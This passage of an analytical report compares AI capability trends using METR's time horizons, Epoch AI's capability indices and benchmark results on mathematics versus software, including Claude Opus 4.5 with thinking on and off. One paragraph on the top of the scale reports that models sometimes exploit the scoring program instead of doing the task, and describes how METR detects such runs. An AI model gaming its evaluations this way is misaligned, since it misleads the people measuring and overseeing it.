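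METR's estimates suggest, however, that the fast growth began before reasoning models, which then continued it. The estimates barely moved between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (about 8.5 minutes) and GPT-4o in May 2024. They then tripled to 29 minutes in five months, with no reasoning model involved. METR ran GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same harness, so the harness can't explain the jump. OpenAI's o1, released two months later, raised the estimate by only about a third.

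*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to discount that early jump. Fithian refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Kwa and colleagues report a possible cause. They watched 50 recordings of their contractors and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 15-minute task may not be much harder than a 5-minute one if most of the extra time goes on reading.

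If Fithian is right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time horizon tripled almost entirely within a range where longer tasks are barely harder, so the gain represents little progress, while the reasoning models' rise from half an hour to five hours was much harder to achieve. His result is the best argument that the reasoning period was different, but it doesn't show that written reasoning was the cause.

### Doubling times

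METR's estimates of the doubling time, in days, depend on the starting year and on the suite:

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR reused the old values for models from before 2023, so the two figures in the top row share their early data. Kwa and colleagues originally reported a doubling time of 207 days for the whole period, with an interval from 166 to 240.

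Much of the change in the post-2023 doubling time comes from older models doing worse on the new suite and newer ones doing better. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. This is natural when tasks are added without a rigid selection rule, but as a result, a change of about a third in the suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth. The figures since 2024 rest on few models, and Kwa and colleagues said in 2025 that they had low confidence in theirs.

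In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of a statistical fit that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so growth is slightly slower than the table suggests. But a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, about a month of progress at the pace since 2024, so it does not remove the acceleration. Epoch AI has also found a break in METR's series.

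### Reasoning or learning to act

Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth may come from what they call agency training, an explanation that does not depend on long chains of thought. In agency training, developers use reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes to make models better at taking many actions in a row toward a goal. This could overlap with reasoning training, since the same reward can shape both what a model writes and what it does.

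Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far behind o1-preview on AIME 2024 but scored higher on METR's tasks. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 46% of HCAST tasks and 11% of RE-Bench tasks, compared with 44% and 2% for o1-preview. The HCAST gap is too small to matter, and RE-Bench has only seven tasks, but the model with much weaker mathematics at least kept up.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, did considerably better than o3 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. By contrast, METR put the time horizon of its June 2025 version at only about 39 minutes, the same as o1's half a year earlier and less than half of o3's. Gemini had both reasoning training and thinking at run time, so these are not enough to produce a long horizon. Google may have trained it less on multi-step work, and METR's harness may also have suited it badly.

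METR's reading of failed runs points the same way. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 into categories:

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed action | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

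The clearest difference is that o1 rarely got stuck in a loop. Long thinking might help a model notice that a command has failed three times for the same reason. But Kwa and colleagues saw models recover better from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. o1 may also have reasoned better than GPT-4 despite the failure counts, because the tasks it failed were harder.

METR gave o1-preview and o1 special harnesses because these early reasoning models seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. The harness for o1, Triframe, prompts the model for a plan, then for three possible commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model rates all six twice, and Triframe runs the command with the highest average rating. Some of o1's 39-minute time horizon may therefore come from the deliberation that Triframe added at every step.

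The harness matters less for later models. METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and ReAct, a bare agent loop. It also ran GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant. METR then gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, 32 million per run, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. Evidently neither the developer's elaborate harness nor a larger token budget produced the five-hour horizon. But every harness METR tested let the model act in a loop, so the comparisons don't show how much the loop itself contributes.

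The successful runs weren't especially long either. METR notes that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents often write code in one attempt that a person would build up in stages, and they need to look up less information.

METR's comparison tables give one horizon per model on each suite, which combines the effects of training, thinking and acting. Running the same model on these tasks with thinking on and then off would better isolate the effect of written reasoning. On a different set of tasks that models must answer without written reasoning, even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*.

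### Clean tasks and usable work

A program checks every task in METR's suite, so the suite may measure the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do, and the horizon may grow much faster than the models' usefulness. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and unrealistic. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models' horizons were in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could train on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

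Kwa and colleagues accept much of this. Their tasks involve no other agents and rarely penalize a single mistake, and the environments change only when the model changes them. To test how much such conditions matter, they rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the model has to use a limited resource or coordinate with something in real time. Each additional kind lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, after controlling for task length. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

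However, among tasks under an hour, success rates rose as much in the messier half as in the cleaner half, by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is good evidence against a plateau on mildly messy work, but weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even the messiest tasks in the suite were scored automatically.

For a more realistic test, METR gave GPT-4o, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 five real issues from one of its own code repositories, splitting one issue into two. The repository's maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work, giving 1 to a change they could merge unaltered and 0 to one that needed a fundamental rewrite.

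On the two issues where models did well, o1 averaged 0.875 and 0.85, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.45 and 1.0, and GPT-4o 0.35 and 0. On the other four, every model scored zero or close to it. One of these only required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in under five minutes, but no model finished it in about 30 attempts. Six issues are too few to rank o1 against Claude with much confidence. The failures are more informative, because they show that every model can fail a task that is trivial for someone who knows the code.

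METR's contractors also struggled, taking between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers on the four issues where METR could compare them. The models' success matched what METR would expect from the contractors' times. Dividing Opus 4.5's 289-minute horizon by those ratios suggests a horizon of about 16 to 58 minutes for someone who already knows the codebase, though four issues in one repository are far too few to establish the conversion.

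METR reported in August 2025 that performance drops substantially when work is judged holistically for usability instead of scored automatically. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short web summary, reports a similar gap, with maintainers rejecting half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. The summary is weak evidence for the exact figure, but the direction is plausible because training that rewards only passing tests doesn't encourage a model to follow a project's conventions. None of these comparisons shows how the gap has changed over time, and a constant gap would lower every horizon without changing the doubling time.

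### The top of the scale

METR's suite is running short of hard tasks. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* that most tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that it needed to add much longer ones. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, but only 5 of those ratings are based on measured human times, and the rest are estimates. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

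The 80% horizon has not yet hit this ceiling, and it has risen less. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose about 2.4-fold, from 4.9 hours to 12, while the 80% horizon rose about 1.4-fold, from 49 minutes to 70. The improvement was therefore much smaller for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it than the 50% horizon suggests.

Cheating makes the longest time horizons even harder to estimate. Models sometimes exploit the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR looks for such runs with language models and keyword searches, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR scores these runs. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, where a rise from 50% to 60% success corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, reclassifying a modest number of runs can change the estimate by hours.

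METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff reportedly judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

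### The April 2025 prediction

In a forum discussion in April 2025, just after o3's release, a METR researcher guessed that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which developers can use for reinforcement learning. He guessed that on more realistic tasks they would keep doubling every seven months, as before. He expected this difference to end at some point, either because developers learned to train on realistic tasks or because reinforcement learning reached diminishing returns.

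He was about right on well-defined tasks. The horizon grew sixfold in less than ten months, from o3's 121 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, doubling about every 3.8 months. This rate is very uncertain, since the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 would mean a doubling every seven months.

Progress on easily checked tasks may have sped up since then. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't properly check the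 conclusion.

The prediction about realistic tasks is harder to judge. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real work at those companies than METR's chart implies. Naam reports that the 80% success horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. The METR researcher had expected slower growth. But Naam compares real work with extrapolations, and METR had no reliable measurements above 16 hours.

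The researcher therefore seems to have been right that realistic work would lag, but nobody has tested his figure of seven months. To test it, METR would need results on realistic tasks, with human judges and timings, for models as far back as GPT-4o.

It is also unclear whether the fast pace on checkable tasks can last. *METR time horizons*, another LessWrong post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' spending on compute. Developers could raise that share quickly while it was small, but they can't keep multiplying it once it is large.

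## Epoch AI's comparisons of mathematics and software on a common scale

METR's time horizons come almost entirely from software and other technical work at a computer, so they can't show whether reasoning models improved more in mathematics. Epoch AI has tried three ways of putting the two fields on one scale. In 2025 it converted the gains of early reasoning models into equivalent amounts of pre-training compute. In April 2026 it compared the pace of progress before and after reasoning models. It also publishes a general capability index, with separate versions for mathematics and software.

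### Gains converted into compute

Models that developers pre-train with more compute usually score higher on benchmarks. In August 2025 Epoch AI used this regularity to estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The resulting ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
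2. Fit an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, that gives the expected score for any amount of pre-training compute.
3. Take the reasoning model's score and read the curve backward, to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach it.
4. Divide that amount by the compute that went into the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

In its simplest form, the curve is

$$\text{score}(C) = \sigma(a + b \log_{10} C)$$

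Here $C$ is compute and $b$ is how much the log-odds of a correct answer rise when compute grows tenfold. If the ordinary model lies on the curve and the reasoning model gains $\Delta$ in log-odds, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = 10^{\Delta / b}$$

Suppose ten times the compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and a reasoning model scores 80% where its counterpart scored 50%. The gain in log-odds is 1.39, so the compute-equivalent gain is $10^{1.39/1.5}$, or about 8.4.

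Dividing by $b$ allows comparisons between fields. A gain of 0.7 in log-odds, the larger estimate for o1 on SWE-bench Verified, would be equivalent to 25 times the compute on a benchmark where each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.5, but 2.2 times where each tenfold increase adds 2. In principle, o1's small gain in software could match its large gain in mathematics when both are converted to compute, if extra compute alone does little to help models fix repository bugs.

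Epoch's estimates can't show how much reasoning models improved at software compared with mathematics, because they don't cover software. Epoch chose the three benchmarks with the most data: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions), MATH Level 5 (hard high school contest problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice exams in the style of the AIME). On GPQA Diamond, o1 performed like a version of GPT-4o with roughly nine times the compute. Estimates of this multiplier for early reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch thinks these models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. On these benchmarks, the improvement was plausibly bigger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

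Epoch also states that the returns to reasoning are much larger in mathematics and programming than elsewhere, but its compute estimates support only the claim about mathematics.

The method also attributes all of the improvement within a model family to compute, although newer models have better algorithms too. This makes compute look more effective than it is, so the estimates may be too low. The largest estimated gains correspond to models that nobody could build, because there isn't enough text to pre-train them.

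Choosing the right non-reasoning model to compare with a reasoning model is also hard. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Epoch had too little data to fit a curve for DeepSeek, and it warned that V3 had learned partly from the output of an early version of R1 built on an older model. If so, V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, and the earlier comparison of V3 with R1 understates the effect of that training.

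### Splitting the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the thinking channel. Epoch used this to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of thinking at run time. It assumed that 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, because Anthropic described the mode without thinking as an upgrade of the older model.

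The gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off is then an estimate of the effect of training, and the further gain from switching thinking on is an estimate of the effect of thinking at run time. Epoch found that the two effects were about equal. Since they multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

However, 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so the half of the gain that Epoch attributes to training includes some extra reasoning written in the answers. It also includes anything else Anthropic changed between October 2024 and February 2025. Turning thinking on increased output by another factor of 10 to 20, so the second half of the gain took far more tokens than the first. Larger thinking budgets tended to produce larger gains, so the split also depends on the budget.

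With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

Epoch then compared matching reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in its collection that had scores for both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models scored barely higher on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction.

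Epoch suspects that developers have more trouble training models on tasks that are hard to check, though it admits this doesn't explain everything. On AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, o1 beat GPT-4.5, which has no reasoning training but a reputation for good writing. The 10% figure probably overstates how widely useful reasoning is, because most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on such tasks.

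### Did progress speed up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 10-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which lets readers compare rates of progress between periods.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures for a change in the rate of progress: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics index and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The mathematics index combines results on MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath (Epoch's own set of expert-level problems) and the contests in MathArena.

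For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked the curve's predictions against the next six months of data, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This penalizes curves that fit the past well only because they are flexible.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best fit three of the four measures, all except WeirdML V2. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. So progress accelerated both in mathematics and on METR's mostly software tasks. The study doesn't show which accelerated more, because several other accelerating curves fit each measure nearly as well, and Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate.

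In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the result for the ECI. The best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, the reasoning line began almost 5 points above the other, the equivalent of about nine months of progress at the old pace. Individual models jumped further:

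| Counterpart | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI | Gain | Years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1 | 142.7 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 | 1.1 |

When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, o1's gain over GPT-4o should have lengthened the horizon more than sixfold, but on METR's original suite it grew a little over fourfold. METR's estimates have wide intervals, so this is only weak evidence that o1 improved less at long tasks than on the average benchmark.

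In this analysis, "reasoning" covers several changes. Epoch points out that within a few months developers began using more compute at run time, doing more reinforcement learning and having models write out their reasoning. In its September update, Epoch counted every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, so the two lines overlap for less than six months. The steeper line also reflects later improvements, such as training on real code repositories and with tools. The line is good evidence that progress was faster in this period, but much weaker evidence that longer chains of thought caused it.

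The timing of the acceleration is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that of METR's horizon to October 2024. The April date may be an artifact, because a fitted line that can change slope but not jump would have to bend early to match a sudden rise in September. Still, METR's horizon estimates tripled between May and October 2024 without a reasoning model.

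AIGazine, a news site, reports that Epoch now uses each model's strongest result across all its settings. If so, the index can't be used to compare a model's performance with thinking on and off.

### The exception: WeirdML V2

WeirdML V2 tests whether models can write code that solves unusual machine-learning problems. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fits the results best, so models kept improving at the same rate after reasoning models arrived.

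Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. This explanation is more convincing than the lack of tools, since R1 made large gains in mathematics and contest programming without them. On WeirdML V2, skill at contest problems apparently didn't speed up progress on less familiar code.

The result fits DeepSeek's explanation for R1's small gain on repository bugs, that models improve most on the kinds of task they are trained on. If reasoning training had produced a general ability to think through code, progress on WeirdML V2 should have accelerated. But it is a single benchmark with only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and Epoch warns that this leaves little statistical power to detect a break in the trend.

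Epoch also cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and developers have deliberately pushed for progress.

### Separate indices for mathematics and software

Epoch also calculates a Math-ECI and an SWE-ECI, for software engineering. They look like the obvious way to compare progress in the two fields, but they can't be used for that, because of how Epoch builds them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for the predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

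$$\text{predicted score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ measures how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch first estimates difficulties and slopes for the general index, using all benchmarks. It then keeps those values fixed and re-estimates each model's capability separately from its mathematics scores and its software scores.

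On the hypothetical benchmarks from the start of the report, mathematics rose from 20% to 80% and software from 60% to 70%. Suppose the older model has a general ECI of 130 and the newer one 150. Fitting these scores requires a slope of 0.139 per ECI point for the mathematics benchmark and 0.022 for the software benchmark. If Epoch then estimated the newer model's capability from either benchmark alone, it would get 150. Both fields would appear to have gained 20 points, because the different slopes cancel out the difference in score gains.

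Suppose another developer's model scores 80% in mathematics and 75% in software. It gets a Math-ECI of 150 and an SWE-ECI of about 161, because 5 extra percentage points in software count for a lot on this scale. The indices are therefore good at showing that one developer's models are unusually strong in a field compared with other models, and they can also show a sudden jump by one model. But Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether one field gained more than the other over the years.

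### Developers' profiles

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score higher on the SWE-ECI than on the general index and lower on the Math-ECI. The gap in mathematics may be closing, because Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general index on the Math-ECI.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, is stronger in mathematics than in software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it had the highest general score in September 2026, at 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. It scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, although Fable 5.1's general score was two points lower than Astra's.

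A three-point lead in software is weak evidence. For Claude Fable 5, a slightly older model, Epoch's 90% interval on the general index runs from 159 to 166, and the SWE-ECI uses fewer benchmarks. The ranking also changes with the test. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, put it first on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. The two models are nearly tied on Artificial Analysis's coding index, where the software company Vellum lists Astra at 67.0 and Fable 5.1 at 67.2. On FrontierSWE v2, another coding benchmark, Astra scored 65.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 56.3%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

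Both companies have released newer models since then. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the ECI, but that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks. Because the ECI is a general score, we can't tell from it whether the earlier split between mathematics and software remains.

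The lasting difference between Claude and OpenAI's models in their relative strength at mathematics and software is more informative than any one ranking. Both companies train reasoning models, so reasoning training alone doesn't determine this balance. The difference also predates Anthropic's reasoning models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a similar profile compared with GPT-4o. The most likely cause is each company's choice of training data, though neither publishes enough about that data to confirm this.

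### How fast FrontierMath fell

Scores on a single hard benchmark show progress in mathematics more directly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and Epoch published a corrected version, v2, in June 2026. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page with figures that OpenAI released, as reproduced by The Next Web (2026) and Vellum.

| Model | Release | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
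| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% |

In October 2025, a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page estimated that models could then solve less than 70% of FrontierMath as a whole. By late November 2026, the best score on Tier 4 was 100%. In September, Epoch had announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026.

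Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much less in Epoch's records over about the same year, from 77% for Opus 4.5 to a best score of 83%. This is weak evidence that software progress stalled while mathematics advanced quickly, because scores near the top of the benchmark are unreliable, as Vals AI's 97% for Claude Opus 5 shows.

How quickly a benchmark saturates also depends on how much its problems vary in difficulty. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, the general ECI rose by about 15 points and the log-odds on Tier 4 rose by 5.1, or about 0.34 per point. At that slope, a model family goes from 10% to 90% in 13 points, which takes less than a year at the recent pace. Slopes are steep when a benchmark's problems are about equally hard, because models become able to solve most of them at nearly the same time. A benchmark that mixes 15-minute fixes with tasks of several hours would saturate more slowly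 even if models were improving just as fast at software.

Comparing models released at about the same time avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than three weeks apart. GPT-5.2's odds of solving a Tier 4 problem were about nine times as high as Opus 4.5's, but on SWE-bench Verified Opus 4.5 scored 77% and GPT-5.2 scored 74%, a difference within sampling error. In late 2025, a model could evidently be among the best at fixing repository bugs while failing nearly all of the hardest mathematics problems.

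## Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking switched on and off

Like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 can run with or without extended thinking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports software scores for the same weights in both modes. This comparison is the cleanest published measure of what thinking at run time adds to software performance.

### The software scores

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on three versions of SWE-bench, both with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens and with no thinking, and averaged five trials for each score. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a much harder set of 1,865 problems. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 problems in nine programming languages. The last two columns are calculated from the scores, assuming Anthropic ran every problem in each set.

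| Benchmark | Thinking | No thinking | Difference | Standard error | Largest plausible gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 80.9% | −0.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.6% | 52.0% | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Thinking did not raise any of the three scores. To see how large a gain the results could have missed, treat every attempt as an independent toss of a coin that lands on success with probability $p$. With $n$ tasks and $k$ trials in each mode, the standard error of the difference between the modes is

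$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{n k}}$$

On SWE-bench Verified, with a success rate of about 81% over 2,500 attempts per setting, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +1.9 points, so a gain of more than about 2 points from extended thinking is unlikely. A gain at the top of that interval, from 80.9% to 82.8%, would be 0.13 in log-odds. On the same benchmark, o1 gained at least three times as much over GPT-4o.

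Both modes attempted the same 500 tasks. Attempts at the same task aren't independent, because the model probably solves or fails many tasks every time, so chance affects the scores less than the formula assumes. The 2-point limit is therefore, if anything, too large for these tasks. It is less reliable for repository work in general, because thinking might help with some kinds of bug and hurt with others, and 500 tasks from 12 Python projects are a narrow sample of bugs.

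The Multilingual row deserves little weight. Right after describing that benchmark, Anthropic writes that it ran "this evaluation" with thinking turned off, but the table also gives a score with thinking. The two scores match to a tenth of a point, which would happen only a few percent of the time with two separate sets of 1,500 attempts, so one may be a copy of the other.

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 at two thinking budgets on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model scored 57.76% ± 1.05% with 64,000 tokens and 59.27% ± 1.34% with 128,000. The margins are single standard errors (the formula for the standard error of a proportion reproduces both from the trial counts of 2,225 and 1,335). The 1.5-point difference has a standard error of 1.7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of almost 5. Anthropic gives no Terminal-Bench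 score without thinking, so these results show only that doubling an already large budget did not clearly improve the score.

Outside results agree with Anthropic's but are less precise. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Thinking)* (2025) reported at launch that the thinking and nonthinking variants took the top two places in its SWE-bench Verified ranking. HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents at Princeton University, includes CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of published papers. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* both list 42.22% with one harness. With the other, the plain variant scored 33.33% and the "High" variant 31.11%. "High" cost less to run with both harnesses. If "High" means a high reasoning setting, as the name suggests, the extra reasoning did not raise the scores. But the scores correspond to 19, 15 and 14 of the benchmark's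 45 tasks, and 45 tasks are far too few to detect even a 15-point gain.

### The same model on mathematics and puzzles

Thinking did help Opus 4.5 on other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gives the model 70 on its Intelligence Index with reasoning and 60 without. The index averages ten benchmarks, including science questions, contest programming and some command-line work, so it doesn't show which of them account for the 10-point gain.

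The index also allows a comparison between the effects of thinking and newer training. Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scored 59 with thinking on, slightly below Opus 4.5 without thinking. On this mixture of tests, moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 added 11 points and switching thinking on added 10. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 6.4 points above Opus 4.1's 74.5%, and thinking added nothing.

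Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Nonthinking)* ranks the model 4th of 50 on SWE-bench, 36th of 82 on AIME and 31st of 90 on LiveCodeBench, whose problems resemble those of programming contests. Ranks are a crude measure, since they depend on which rivals the evaluator has tested. Still, the model ranked much lower on AIME and LiveCodeBench, which test the two kinds of problem on which DeepSeek's R1 had gained most from reasoning training.

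Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on scored 92.77% on AIME 2025, and 100% when it could also run Python. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Reasoning)* reproduces Artificial Analysis's measurement of 91.3% for the reasoning mode.

Anthropic warns that leaked answers may have inflated Opus 4.5's AIME score. One AIME problem asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. Of the $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ subsets, 27,904 qualify, so the probability is 109/128 and the contest answer is $109 + 128 = 237$. In the transcript that Anthropic published, Opus 4.5 counted the 27,904 subsets correctly but then wrongly subtracted one for the empty set, which the count had already excluded. Its fraction led to $27{,}903 + 32{,}768 = 60{,}671$, but its final line gives 237.

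Anthropic found that rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers remained in the training data despite its efforts to remove them. A model can recall a leaked answer without thinking, and the thinking score is already near the maximum, so leaks should raise the nonthinking score at least as much as the thinking score. Comparing the two modes on leaked contest problems would therefore tend to understate the value of thinking.

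ARC-AGI is a better test in this respect. In these puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the solver sees two or three pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, at least two untrained testers solved each task. The foundation tests AI models on puzzles it keeps off the public web.

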